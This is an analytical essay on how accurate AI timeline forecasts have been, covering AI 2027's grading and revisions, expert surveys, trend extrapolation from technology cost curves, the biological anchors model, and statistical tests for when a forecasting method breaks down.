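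| Measure | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Best SWE-bench Verified score, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's yearly revenue rate | $18bn | about $20bn |
| Leading company worth $500bn | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading American company's lead over its rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

The SWE-bench forecast was particularly poor. The starting score was 72%, so the best model gained 2.5 points where the group had expected 13.

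The time horizon result depends on which prediction is graded, because AI Futures Project's published graph of its expected trajectory contained an error. METR's 80% time horizon moved at 0.66 times the pace on that graph, but at 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory from the model the graph was supposed to be based on. The group discloses both figures. A strict grader would use the graph, because readers saw it in April 2025, while someone testing the model would use the corrected trajectory.

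Research speed-up was the furthest behind the scenario. By the end of 2025, the group's estimate of how much AI accelerated software research was about what it had originally assumed for the start of the scenario, mainly because it had lowered its estimate for early 2025 after METR ran a randomised trial in which programmers took longer when they could use AI tools. The blog Second Thoughts points out that the speed-up was only 17% of the prediction. It also objects that the 65% figure mostly reflects benchmark scores and data-centre construction, which are not closely related to what AI can do in the real world. A reply to the post says that revenue has since overtaken the scenario. That is a fair answer about AI's usefulness, but the scenario's dates depend on how much AI speeds up research.

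The average also depends on how one groups the predictions. Seven of the 15 concerned computing power, so the group averaged within categories first and got 58–66%. Averaging the individual predictions gives 75%, and their median is 84%. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), an outside review from that autumn, found that events were running about a month behind the scenario, because nearly everything predicted for August had happened by the end of September. Events therefore took six months to cover five months of the scenario, a pace of 83%.

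Kokotajlo's own median forecast implied almost exactly the 65% pace that the group later measured. In the scenario, the intelligence explosion begins in January 2027, 21 months after publication, but his median when it appeared was already 2028. A one-year delay would make the wait 33 months, and 21/33 is 64%. Eli Lifland, a co-author, told Filan in *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* that moving the story to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a great deal of rewriting, so the team made few changes. Astral Codex Ten suggested reading the story as roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario.

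### One ratio for the whole future

To turn a pace into a new forecast, the group divides the time remaining in the scenario by the multiplier:

new date = publication date + (scenario date − publication date)/*m*

At *m* = 0.65, the explosion would start after 32 months instead of 21 and end after 51 instead of 33, so it would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The choice of average matters a lot, since a multiplier of 0.58 moves the start to spring 2028 and 0.84 moves it to spring 2027.

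The formula assumes that whatever slowed progress in 2025 will slow every later stage in the same proportion, but one year of data can't distinguish a lasting difference in speed from a fixed delay. After nine months at 65% of the forecast pace, progress was about three months behind the forecast. If it stayed three months behind, the explosion would start in April 2027 instead of December.

AI Futures Project didn't fully trust the constant ratio either. It expected computing power and research staff to grow more slowly, and after adjusting for this it moved its forecast of the explosion to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. The assumption is weakest at the start of 2027, when the scenario shifts from mostly familiar kinds of progress to AI systems improving themselves. Accurate predictions through 2026 would be little evidence of how fast that self-improvement would go.

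In August 2026, AI Futures Project raised its estimate to between 70% and 90%, using 75% as its working figure. At that pace, an automated coder would arrive in mid-2027. Some of the rise may come from a change in grading, because the group had dropped its old benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the bad SWE-bench one, and its computing predictions for late 2025. As in the 2021 essay, politics was harder to predict than coding. The group reported a clear miss in the scenario's chapter on mid-2026, in which China's government merges the country's AI projects and prioritizes computing power. As far as the group knew, this hadn't happened.

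Naam is more critical, arguing that the original scenario overstates the length of real research tasks AI can do by more than a hundredfold. Kokotajlo and colleagues had warned in advance of a gap between METR's tasks and real work. So the scenario can be on schedule by METR's measure and still mislead readers who assume its task lengths apply to real work.

### Revisions, and who can check them

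Kokotajlo's forecasts have since moved in both directions. The milestones below differ, so only neighbouring rows with the same milestone are directly comparable.

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2024 | Intelligence explosion | 2027 |
| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion | 2028 |
| Early 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 |
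| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | About the end of 2028 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 |

AI reaches the superhuman AI researcher milestone when a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on the best human team without AI.

The August revision was small but relied on new reasoning. The group had become dissatisfied with time horizons because nobody knows what horizon an automated coder would need. It added forecasts based on revenue and on coding uplift, which is how much AI speeds up a company's programmers. A simple version of the uplift forecast assumes that uplift minus one doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo put the current uplift at 2, the doubling time at five months and the level needed for an automated coder at 20. Uplift minus one would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂(19), or about 4.2, doublings and gives a date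 around May 2028.

An outsider can easily check this arithmetic but not the inputs, which come partly from surveys of Anthropic's staff and from another researcher's private estimate. Anthropic's staff had put their uplift at 4 in April, and starting from that figure would bring the date forward to about September 2027. Kokotajlo was struck that three methods gave him similar answers. But AI Futures Project acknowledges that its forecasters may have unconsciously chosen inputs that confirmed their existing views, and that Lifland had seen the simple model's results before choosing his inputs.

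The November revision was much larger. Lifland's median for a superhuman AI researcher had been about 2030, according to Zvi in *Quickly, There's No Time*. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect one in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work will exist before 2028.

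The main reason was METR's report on Anthropic, in which METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the company's roughly twofold acceleration. Lifland and colleagues convert this into a 1.7-times speed-up from AI, which they place five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Eight months earlier, research speed-up had been the scenario's most overoptimistic prediction. By November 2026, 19 months after publication, progress at a constant 75% of the scenario's pace would have reached its 14th month. Measured by research speed-up, progress had apparently reached the 24th month, so the 75% ratio had not held for even three months.

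The five-month figure is uncertain, however. If AI caused 80% of a 1.9-fold acceleration, its contribution is 1 + 0.8 × 0.9, or about 1.7. With a 1.3-fold acceleration, the bottom of METR's range, the same calculation gives only 1.24. Lifland and colleagues also say they published quickly and may have made modelling errors, though they doubt any would change the main conclusion.

In August, even the most aggressive version of their own model, Kokotajlo's, gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November. A well-calibrated forecaster should see an outcome this unlikely about once in 25 forecasts, so this one miss doesn't refute the model, but it favours, by at least five to one, any rival that gave the result a 20% chance. Zvi reports that METR's staff had not expected a substantial acceleration either, although six weeks earlier Anthropic had published an estimate of at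 least 1.5.

Few people can check the evidence behind the revision, because Anthropic redacted so much of it. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at the company, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), but a sceptic of the intelligence explosion wrote that their report "is missing too much". Critics add that METR depends on Anthropic for its access. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He says that publishing the details would have shown competitors how to go faster, and has promised a separate analysis from the company.

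Zvi thinks a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is somewhat less than 50% likely and worries that some people are now overreacting. He also argues that past predictive failures matter less than what happens next. That would be right if everyone could examine the evidence. But when a company keeps the best evidence secret, readers have to rely more on the judgement of whoever interprets it, and past accuracy is one of the few things they can check. Kokotajlo's 2021 essay, however, reasons about language models from public information, so it doesn't test how well he interprets a heavily redacted report about one company.

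Frequent revisions also make it harder to say which forecast should count. A commenter on *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* asked how much the estimates would change with each new data point, and whether anyone would anticipate a large change. Forecasters should revise their estimates when the evidence changes, but this leaves supporters and critics with several versions to choose from afterwards. If a superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027, for example, supporters will point to the scenario's title and critics to the forecast of August 2026.

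A fairer method is to score each day's forecast and average the scores. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of an event happening by the end of 2027 at 45% for nine months, then 20% for ten months, then 60% for the last fourteen. The average Brier score is 0.34 if the event happens on the final day and 0.22 if it hasn't happened by then. Someone who said 50% throughout would score 0.25 either way. Grading only the last forecast would give 0.16 if the event happened and leave out the ten months at 20%.

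## Whether a forecasting method keeps working

The fourth premise is harder to meet for a method with fixed rules than for a person, who can adapt. The same rules have to keep working after the source of progress changes. Expert judgement, trend extrapolation and causal models have all existed long enough for some of their forecasts to fail.

### Expert guesses since 1950

In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) studied 257 predictions about AI going back to 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these dates to a single year, using the midpoint if the predictor gave a range, and calculated how many years after the prediction it fell.

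Armstrong and Sotala classed 62 predictions as expert, and 21 of these (34%) put human-level AI 16 to 25 years away. So did 13 of the 33 non-expert predictions (39%). Fifteen predictions had failed by 2012, and their lead times were similar. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that nobody had useful expertise in AI timelines. They had expected this, because experts do best at repetitive tasks with quick feedback, while the arrival of human-level AI is a single event that may be decades away.

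The comparison with non-experts was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published data had no column for expertise. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column that recorded how each person reached a date, in which "expert authority" was one of eight options. The futurist Ray Kurzweil therefore sometimes counted as an expert and sometimes as a non-expert, depending on whether he gave reasons. Sotala (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, accepted the correction and pointed out that Grace could find the error only because the data were public.

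Armstrong found that predictions differed by the person's field. Among researchers working specifically on AGI, 54% of predictions fell 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% among other AI researchers. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* removed duplicates and other doubtful entries, which left 65 predictions. Among those from 2000 onwards, the median date was 2033 for AGI researchers and 2051 for other AI researchers. This compares 13 people with 16, and people who expect AGI soon are presumably more likely to work on it, so the difference doesn't show which group knows more.

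The clustering is more worrying than the mix-up over experts. If people were forecasting a particular year, the predicted time until AI should shrink by one year each year. In the cleaned data it didn't shrink, and the date of a prediction had a correlation of only 0.13 with the predicted number of years until AI. In 1962, the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that AI would arrive in 1978. In 1970, he guessed about 1994. However, most of the predictions come from a span of only twenty years, so the pattern is weak evidence about how people forecast over longer periods.

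The collection is also less varied than its size suggests. Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, traced 46 of the 65 predictions to three sources: five of the earliest AI scientists, 18 futurists who mostly knew each other in the 1990s, and 23 people who answered one blogger's interview questions in 2011 and 2012. Muehlhauser also thinks people exaggerate how much early hype there was. In a 1972 survey of 67 computer scientists, 27% expected adult human-level AI within 20 years, but 42% correctly expected it to take more than 50.

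The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus is a better test of the fourth premise than any of the optimists. In 1965 he argued that the AI methods of the time would not lead to human-level intelligence. Muehlhauser read the original report and found it largely correct, for roughly the right reasons. But Dreyfus often wrote that something was impossible for a "digital computer" when he meant a computer programmed with the techniques of the 1960s. His argument, and therefore his record, covers only that approach to AI. Anyone who trusted his wording because he had been right would have expected neural networks to fail too.

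### The survey that looked right in 2022

AI researchers seemed to do much better in 2016, when Katja Grace asked 352 of them about 32 milestones, from folding laundry to writing a bestselling novel. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander later compared their median dates with what happened. By his count, they were too early on six milestones and too late on six, as you would expect from unbiased forecasts. They expected AI to write a good high-school history essay in 2023, and Alexander judged that it did so that year. Only one milestone fell outside their 90% range, because AI still couldn't beat the best human players of the video game Angry Birds.

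Grace repeated the survey in the summer of 2022 with the same wording. This time nine milestones came earlier than the median forecast and none came later. Eight of the nine came before the start of the respondents' 90% range. ChatGPT appeared about three months after the survey and met five of the milestones, which the respondents had expected to take between four and ten years. The respondents also gave future dates for some milestones that AI had already reached. Their median forecast for an AI beating a World Series of Poker champion was 2027, but one had done so in 2019.

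Researchers don't usually become worse at forecasting as their field advances. Alexander's explanation is that many of them weren't forecasting a year in the first place. They were expressing how hard a task sounded, and a moderately hard task sounds like five to ten years of work whenever one asks. Between the surveys, six years apart, the median milestone moved three years later. A respondent who always named the same year would have moved it by zero, and one who always named the same distance would have moved it by six. (Only about 6% of the 2022 respondents had also answered in 2016, so some of the change may come from asking different people.)

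If that explanation is right, the good results of 2016 were partly a coincidence. For a milestone reached in 2023, the answer "seven years" was exactly right in 2016, but the same answer in 2022 predicts a date six years too late. The order of the milestones supports this reading. The tasks that researchers expected AI to manage soonest correlated only weakly, at about 0.1 to 0.2, with the ones it did manage. An unexpected change in the overall pace of progress can't explain this weak correlation, because it would move all the dates without changing their order.

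Early grading also made the 2016 survey look more accurate than it was. After six years, a grader can score only milestones that AI has reached or that are overdue. That excluded the survey's median forecast of 2066 for AI proving theorems fit for a top mathematics journal. By 2022, the median had moved to 2037. In August 2026, Cotra judged that AI had arguably written a publishable mathematics paper. That is a lower standard than a top journal, but it already makes the 2066 forecast look decades too late.

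Expert opinion still has some value despite these problems. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) notes that experts who disagree by a century can't all be right, but that the combined distribution of their predictions may still be informative. Readers of an expert survey should at least compare its answers with those from the previous survey, because a median date that gets a year later every year contains little information about when the event will happen.

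### What cost curves show about trends

Trend extrapolation has a much stronger record, and not only in the 2022 tournament, where it beat most individual forecasters. The best evidence comes from the cost of technologies. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, collected cost data for 66 of them, including transistors, solar panels, beer and dozens of chemicals. They modelled the cost of each as a random walk with drift:

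*y*ₜ = *y*ₜ₋₁ + *μ* + *n*ₜ

Here *y* is the logarithm of the cost, *μ* is its average yearly change and *n* is a random shock. In a random walk, each shock permanently shifts every later cost, so the forecast starts from the latest *y* and adds *μ* for each year ahead. The usual alternative fits a straight line through all the data and assumes that costs will return to it after an unusual year.

The errors grow in a predictable way. If a forecaster estimates the average change from *m* years of changes and forecasts *τ* years ahead, the expected squared error, measured in units of the variance of the yearly shocks, is

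(*m* − 1)/(*m* − 3) × (*τ* + *τ*²/*m*)

The *τ* term in the bracket comes from future shocks. The *τ*²/*m* term comes from a small error in the estimated slope, whose effect on the forecast grows with every year the line continues. The two terms are equal when the lead time is as long as the history, and the slope term is larger at longer lead times.

Dividing by the yearly drift turns an error in cost into an error in date. For transistors, the logarithm of the cost fell by 0.50 a year and a typical shock was 0.24, or about half a year of progress. The formula then gives these typical errors:

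| Lead time | Error with 5 years of data | Error with 30 years of data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.7 years | 0.5 years |
| 5 years | 2.1 years | 1.2 years |
| 10 years | 3.7 years | 1.8 years |
| 20 years | 6.8 years | 2.9 years |

Transistors improved unusually steadily. Farmer and Lafond found that technologies that improve faster also have larger shocks, and their fitted line implies that a typical shock equals about a year of progress for most of the technologies. The errors for most would therefore be about twice those in the table, and larger still because good years tend to follow good years, which the simple formula ignores.

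Farmer and Lafond tested the method by going through the past dates in their data and forecasting every later year from each one, using only the previous five years of changes. This produced 8,212 forecasts, 6,391 of them for no more than 20 years ahead. After they adjusted for lead time, each technology's volatility, and the correlation between successive years' changes, the errors followed a single distribution. A forecaster could therefore have known in advance roughly how wrong the method would be. Most experts can't offer that. For example, expert forecasts of the cost of American nuclear power were too low by a factor of about three for several decades. The data contain several structural breaks, but Farmer and Lafond conclude that these weren't large or common enough to ruin the forecasts.

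They dropped 13 of the 66 technologies from their test, including nuclear power, because the full data showed no significant improvement in them. A forecaster in the past couldn't have known which ones to leave out. The result therefore applies to technologies that kept improving, and anyone forecasting AI timelines also has to predict whether AI will keep improving.

The formula also suggests caution about short trends in AI. A forecaster who relies only on the faster growth in METR's time horizon since 2024 has less than three years of data, so error in the estimated slope adds more uncertainty to any forecast for 2030 or later than future surprises do.

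Comparing a forecast with one based on a second trend may not provide much of a check. Moore's law, in the general form that Farmer and Lafond tested, relates cost to time, while Wright's law relates cost to the total number of units produced. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared the two and found that their errors usually had the same sign and a similar size. If a forecast that extends a trend in AI benchmark scores agrees with one that extends a trend in AI revenue, both may likewise be wrong in the same direction.

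### How often trends break

Farmer and Lafond's data cover at most a few decades for most technologies. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) searched much longer histories, some going back thousands of years, for sudden jumps. It measured each jump by how many years early the new result arrived. For example, if a record had been rising by two units a year and a new machine beat it by 200 units five years later, that was 100 years of progress in five, a jump of 95 years.

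Of 38 trends, 12 (32%) contained at least one clear jump equal to more than a century of progress at the previous rate. Ten events caused all of these jumps. Explosives had improved about fourfold in the thousand years before the first atomic bombs, which released thousands of times more energy per kilogram than TNT. The first transatlantic telegraph cable cut the time to send a short message from over a week to hours.

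The researchers picked trends that they thought would contain jumps, so 32% is closer to an upper limit than to an average. In *A prior for technological discontinuities*, 12 of 50 technologies (24%) had a "big" discontinuity. The author supposes that a third of those would meet AI Impacts' stricter standard, which would make the share 8%. Neither of the two AI trends in the AI Impacts collection had a jump of even ten years' worth of progress. One was the strength of chess programs from 1984 to 2018. The other was image recognition around AlexNet, the neural network that started the deep-learning boom in 2012, although the earlier data cover only two years.

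These figures are reassuring about jumps, but a timeline depends more on changes in the rate of progress. The land speed record never jumped ten years ahead of its overall trend, and AI Impacts' count of jumps includes nothing from it. Yet around the arrival of jet-propelled cars, the record's growth rose from 1.8 to 164 miles per hour a year, and anyone extending the old trend would have been badly wrong within a few years. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, remarks that a change in the growth rate is often the more basic event and that the jump is only its beginning. The highest temperature at which any material superconducts rose by 0.41 degrees a year before a new family of materials appeared in the 1980s, and by 5.7 degrees a year afterwards.

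People who watched the right trend could have foreseen some breaks. Until 1919 the fastest way across the Atlantic was by ship, and liners were getting steadily faster. Planes were improving more quickly but couldn't fly far enough. When a bomber first crossed nonstop, it went about four times as fast as the best liner. Forecasters could not have seen this jump coming from the record for ships, but they would have had a good deal of warning from a chart of how far and how fast planes could fly. Grace makes the same point about the first intercontinental missile, which had to travel far faster than any plane to reach the other side.

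### Tasks that AI can't do yet

Erdil objects to extrapolation because AI forecasters follow the tasks that AI can already partly do, while he expects most of the economic gains to come from tasks that it can't do yet. He criticizes, for example, a 2024 estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI would raise economic output by 0.7% over ten years. Acemoglu multiplied the share of work that current systems could affect by the share worth automating and by the likely savings. Erdil considers this reasonable for a better version of today's language models, but not for the AI that will exist after ten more years of development.

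FrontierMath is a fair test of his argument. The best score on it rose from 2% to 40.7% in about a year. A forecaster who assumed a gain of two points a year would have expected that rise to take 19 years.

A low score can hide steady improvement. Suppose a problem takes ten steps, and a model gets each step right with the same probability. At 70% reliability it solves 3% of such problems, at 80% it solves 11%, at 90% it solves 35% and at 95% it solves 60%. A forecaster who counted only solved problems would see almost no progress and then a surge, even though reliability on single steps had improved steadily. METR's time horizon partly avoids this because its tasks range from very short to many hours long, so models can always complete some of them.

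The forecasters in AI Digest's survey, however, did far better than a straight-line extrapolation. Even those who answered before OpenAI announced o3 expected a score of around 28%, which they couldn't have inferred from FrontierMath's own scores. They had presumably seen other benchmarks go from very low scores to high ones in a few years, and extrapolated from that pattern instead. Those who answered after the announcement had a smaller error, which fits Erdil's claim that extrapolation improves once AI can do part of a task, although they also had a shorter distance to forecast.

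Erdil is right about the narrow method of extending one score, but the test doesn't show that forecasters have to give up on past data. For tasks that AI can't yet do, he prefers to reason from the human brain. The brain performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, or about 10²⁴ in the first 30 years of life. AI developers already have that much computing power, and on most tasks they have as much data as a person sees. They lack an algorithm as good as the brain's. Evolution found the brain's algorithm using fewer than 10⁴⁵ operations.

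Erdil then asks how much computing the search for such an algorithm might take. He guesses that developers had used between 10²⁶ and 10³⁰ operations by early 2025, and that the total would grow a thousandfold by 2030. He assumes the amount needed is equally likely to lie at any order of magnitude between the amount already used and 10⁴⁵. That range spans 15 to 19 orders of magnitude, and developers would cover three of them by 2030, so the search would have a 16–20% chance of succeeding by then. He halves this to allow for errors in the model and gets about a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2030, but adds that the true probability is probably much higher because developers can compensate for a worse algorithm with more computing power.

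Almost all of the 10% comes from assuming that every order of magnitude is equally likely. The estimate also can't predict next year's benchmark scores, so it will build a track record very slowly. Kurzweil used a similar method in 1999 to forecast human-level AI in 2029, and nobody can grade that forecast yet either.

### A causal model with one bad number

The best-known causal model of AI timelines is Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report from 2020. It compares the computing power needed to train a transformative AI with the amount developers will be able to use each year. Nobody knows the first quantity, so Cotra took a weighted average of several guesses from biology, such as the computation done by a human brain over a lifetime or by all animal brains over the course of evolution. She estimated the second by forecasting how much companies would spend, how fast computing would get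 cheaper, and how quickly better algorithms would reduce the computation needed for a given result, then multiplying these to get the growth of "effective compute". Her median date for AGI was in the 2050s, which many forecasters now think is about twenty years too late.

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander explains the error using a report card that John Crox wrote in 2025. Crox graded a later version of the model by Tom Davidson, but most of his criticisms apply to Cotra's too. Cotra and Davidson forecast spending and the price of computing fairly well, so they more or less anticipated the boom in giant data centres. They expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Their largest error was in algorithmic progress, which they put at about 30% a year when it was actually about 200%.

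Cotra based that estimate mainly on one study of image recognition. By 2019 a network needed 44 times less computation to match AlexNet's 2012 performance, so the requirement halved about every 16 months, an improvement of about 68% a year. Cotra then lowered the rate, because researchers can work directly on a narrow, well-defined test but not on a transformative AI that doesn't exist yet. On a logarithmic scale, roughly 30% of the error in her estimate came from this adjustment and 70% from the trend itself. Matching AlexNet had become an easy task, and later research found that algorithms improve much more slowly on easy tasks, where researchers have already made most of the possible gains, than at the frontier of AI.

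A simplified version of the model shows why this one number mattered so much. Suppose the AI of 2020 was twelve orders of magnitude short of the target, the rough distance that Alexander mentions, and that growth stays constant. The waiting time is then

years = 12/log₁₀(yearly growth in effective compute)

| Assumption | Yearly growth | Years needed |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's and Davidson's growth rate | 3.6 times | 22 |
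| The same, but the target is ten times lower | 3.6 times | 20 |
| Correct computing power, old rate for algorithms | 4.7 times | 18 |
| Old rate for computing power, correct rate for algorithms | 8.3 times | 13 |
| Both correct | 10.7 times | 12 |

A tenfold mistake about the target changes the date by only two years. The biological guesses therefore hardly affect the answer when there are twelve orders of magnitude to cross, although critics spent much of their effort on how strange those guesses were. The growth rate compounds every year, so correcting the algorithmic estimate alone removes nine of the twenty-two years. The smaller errors added up because they all pointed the same way. For example, the model left out the growing length of training runs, which increased the computing power that developers used.

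A reader who graded the model part by part would have given it good marks for spending, hardware and the general idea that more effective compute leads to better AI. Those marks don't show that the date is accurate, because the date depends far more on some parts than on others. They could even mislead the reader into trusting the remaining part.

People could have spotted at the time that algorithmic progress was the weak part. Cotra wrote that she had spent less time on it than on any other main component, and the pseudonymous critic Nostalgebraist complained that she had based it on one paper about image classifiers. But the model used single values where it should have used ranges, as Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research later objected, and it gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's median. In the simplified version, a forecaster who didn't know which rate was right could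 have given equal chances to 30% and 200%, which would have put half the probability on a wait of about 13 years.

### The objection to the whole method

By Alexander's account, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, distrusted the biological guesses and also expected a new approach to AI that the model couldn't represent as a faster rate of algorithmic progress. Similarly, no amount of money could have bought a working aeroplane in 1900, but by 1920 people knew how to build one. In 2012, Armstrong and Sotala had made a related distinction between progress through "grind", meaning effort and money, and progress through insight. They argued that forecasters who rely on grind have to show that no new insight is necessary.

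Alexander replies that no such new approach had appeared by 2026, and that performance has mostly kept improving in line with effective compute. The most obvious change came around 2024, when reasoning models arrived and changed the trend in time horizons. He thinks this was too small to matter over twelve orders of magnitude, and Cotra wasn't forecasting time horizons anyway. He co-wrote *AI 2027*, whose short timelines fit his account of what went wrong, so he has some stake in the question.

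The reply is persuasive about the last six years, but it depends partly on definitions. "Algorithmic progress" can include almost anything that gets better results from the same computing power, so the model can accommodate most innovations after the fact. That doesn't help a forecaster who has to choose a growth rate beforehand, because a new technique may fit the model and still make last year's rate useless. So Yudkowsky could be right that the next innovation would spoil the forecast, even if he is wrong about the need for a new approach.

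He also had an argument for earlier dates that didn't depend on which approach would succeed. If deep learning were going to take until the 2050s, researchers would keep looking for something better and might well find it first. Suppose deep learning has a 50% chance of producing AGI before 2050 and some other approach independently has a 30% chance. The chance that at least one succeeds by then is 1 − 0.5 × 0.7, or 65%. A model of only one approach leaves out the chance that another gets there first, so its date will tend to be too late even if its numbers are correct.

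When Crox put measured growth rates into Davidson's version of the model, it gave a date of 2030 for AGI. Alexander takes this as a sign that the method was sound, since the corrected date matches what many forecasters now expect. But those forecasters have seen the same rapid progress that produced the new growth rates, so their agreement is only weak evidence for the method. The 2030 date also depends on algorithms continuing to improve at close to their recent rate, and this is the kind of assumption that failed last time.

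## Statistical methods for a process that changes

Cotra's forecast predicted too late a date because it relied on an old growth rate. A forecaster who swaps in the newest rate could make the same mistake if the rate changes again. Economists have worked on this problem for decades because the patterns in inflation, output and share prices also change. They have developed tests for whether a forecasting method has stopped working, and rules for how much old data to keep if it has. Computer scientists have studied a similar problem, in which the best forecaster changes over time.

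### Testing for a breakdown

*Detecting and Predicting Forecast Breakdowns* (Giacomini and Rossi, 2005) defines a forecast breakdown as a model doing significantly worse on new data than on the data used to fit it. By this definition, even an incorrect model avoids a breakdown if it keeps performing as well as its past results suggest.

To run their test, a forecaster fits the model to *m* old observations and then uses it to forecast *n* new ones. The surprise loss for each new observation is its error (the squared error, for instance) minus the average error on the old observations. If nothing has changed, the surprise losses should average about zero. The test statistic is

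*t* = √*n* × (average surprise loss)/*σ*

where *σ* reflects how much the errors vary. In large samples, *t* exceeds 1.645 only 5% of the time by chance.

Suppose a method's squared error averaged 1.0 on 100 old observations and 1.5 on 100 new ones, and that individual squared errors have a standard deviation of 2. For a model fitted once, *σ* is that standard deviation times √(1 + *n*/*m*), or 2.83 here. So *t* is 10 × 0.5/2.83, or 1.77, which counts as a breakdown. With only ten observations on each side, the same increase in error gives a *t* of 0.56, which is not evidence of a breakdown. The average squared error on the new observations would have to rise to about 2.5 for the test to detect one.

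In simulations by Giacomini and Rossi, the test worked well with at least 100 old and 100 new observations, but it gave too many false alarms with 50 old ones. Part of the reason is overfitting. A model with *k* parameters fitted to *m* old observations has a larger error on new data, and the expected gap is 2*k*/*m* times the noise variance. A model with two parameters and 20 old observations is therefore expected to seem worse by 0.2 times the noise variance even if nothing has changed. Subtracting this expected gap removed most of the false alarms.

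Forecast errors can also grow because the world has become noisier, so a breakdown doesn't always mean that the forecaster needs a new model. More noise may leave the best single guess unchanged, but it should widen the range of dates in an AI timeline.

Giacomini and Rossi applied the test to the Phillips curve, which predicts inflation from unemployment, and found some evidence of a breakdown in its forecasts of US inflation. They linked the breakdown to more volatile inflation and to changes in how the Federal Reserve set policy. Their method can also estimate whether a future breakdown is likely, using the economic indicators that accompanied large surprise losses in the past. Doing this for AI would require a record with several breakdowns.

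The test's false-alarm rate also depends on how the date separating old data from new is chosen. Perron and Yamamoto (2018) point out that, for a model fitted once, the procedure is equivalent to testing for a single change in average error at a known date. If someone splits METR's data at 2024 because the chart seems to bend there, they have used the data to choose the date, so the 5% false-alarm rate no longer applies.

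### Why a worse model can forecast better

Some changes harm forecasts far more than others. *Forecasting from Mis-specified Models in the Presence of Unanticipated Location Shifts* (Clements and Hendry, 2010) identifies location shifts, which are changes in a quantity's long-run average, as the main cause of persistent forecast failure. Models that forecast a return to the long-run average are especially vulnerable because they keep forecasting a return to the old average after it has changed.

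The growth of Epoch AI's Capabilities Index makes a convenient example, since it rose from about 8 points a year to about 15 in 2024. Imagine a simplified version in which half of any unusually fast or slow year carries over to the next. A careful forecaster knows this rule exactly and also knows the old average of 8. A lazy forecaster just predicts that growth will be the same as last year. If the long-run average suddenly moves to 15, their forecasts will look like this, leaving out random noise:

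| Year after the shift | Actual growth | Careful forecast | Lazy forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.5 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| 2 | 13.3 | 9.8 | 11.5 |
| 3 | 14.1 | 10.6 | 13.3 |
| 4 | 14.6 | 11.1 | 14.1 |

Neither forecaster predicts the shift. After it, the careful forecast is 3.5 points too low every year until the forecaster revises the average, while the lazy forecaster's error halves each year.

With no shift, the lazy forecaster's expected squared error is a third larger than the careful forecaster's, because last year's growth includes random noise that won't repeat. If the noise has a standard deviation of 2 points, the expected squared errors are 5.3 for the lazy forecaster and 4 for the careful one. Long after the shift, the lazy forecaster's error is still 5.3, while the careful forecaster's is 16.3. The lazy method is therefore worth using if shifts are large or common enough.

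Other changes are much less harmful. Suppose the average stays at 8, but only a quarter of each year's deviation from it carries over to the next year, instead of half. The careful forecast is still right on average, and its squared error rises by 7%. Clements and Hendry call this a stochastic break and note that such breaks can be hard to detect and may barely affect accuracy.

For the same reason, leaving a factor out of a model can be harmless until that factor changes. A model of AI progress based only on the size of training runs lost little accuracy by ignoring thinking time until reasoning models began to use much more of it. Clements and Hendry argue that whether a structural break occurs depends on the model as much as on the world. A model with a term for thinking time might have had no break, but few forecasters would have included that term in 2020.

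The random walk that Farmer and Lafond used for technology costs has some of this protection. It starts from the latest value, so a one-time jump in level affects only its next forecast. But it also uses an average of past growth, so it will be wrong for years if growth speeds up. A forecaster can guard against that too by assuming that the latest growth rate will continue, but the forecast will be noisier.

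Changes in measurement can also look like shifts in the process. Clements and Hendry discuss forecast failures that arise when people fit a model to one version of the data and forecast from another. A forecaster who fitted a trend to METR's old figures and checked it against the new estimate for GPT-5 would have seen an extra 0.63 doublings that came only from the change of tasks.

### How much old data to keep

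After a break, old data are misleading and new data are scarce. Suppose someone wants to know the current average growth per period and has *n* observations from before the break and *m* from after it. The noise has variance *s*², and the break changed the average by *d*. Averaging everything gives an expected squared error of

(*dn*/(*n* + *m*))² + *s*²/(*n* + *m*)

The first term is the bias from including old data, and the second is the effect of noise. Using only the new data removes the bias but gives a noise term of *s*²/*m*.

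With 20 old observations, two new ones and *s* equal to 1, the more accurate method depends on the size of the break, *d*. If *d* is 1, the mean squared error is 0.87 using all the data and 0.50 using only the new data. If *d* is 0.5, the errors are 0.25 and 0.50, so the forecaster does better using all the data even though the process has changed.

Setting the two expressions equal gives the break size at which the choice changes:

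*d* = *s*√(1/*m* + 1/*n*)

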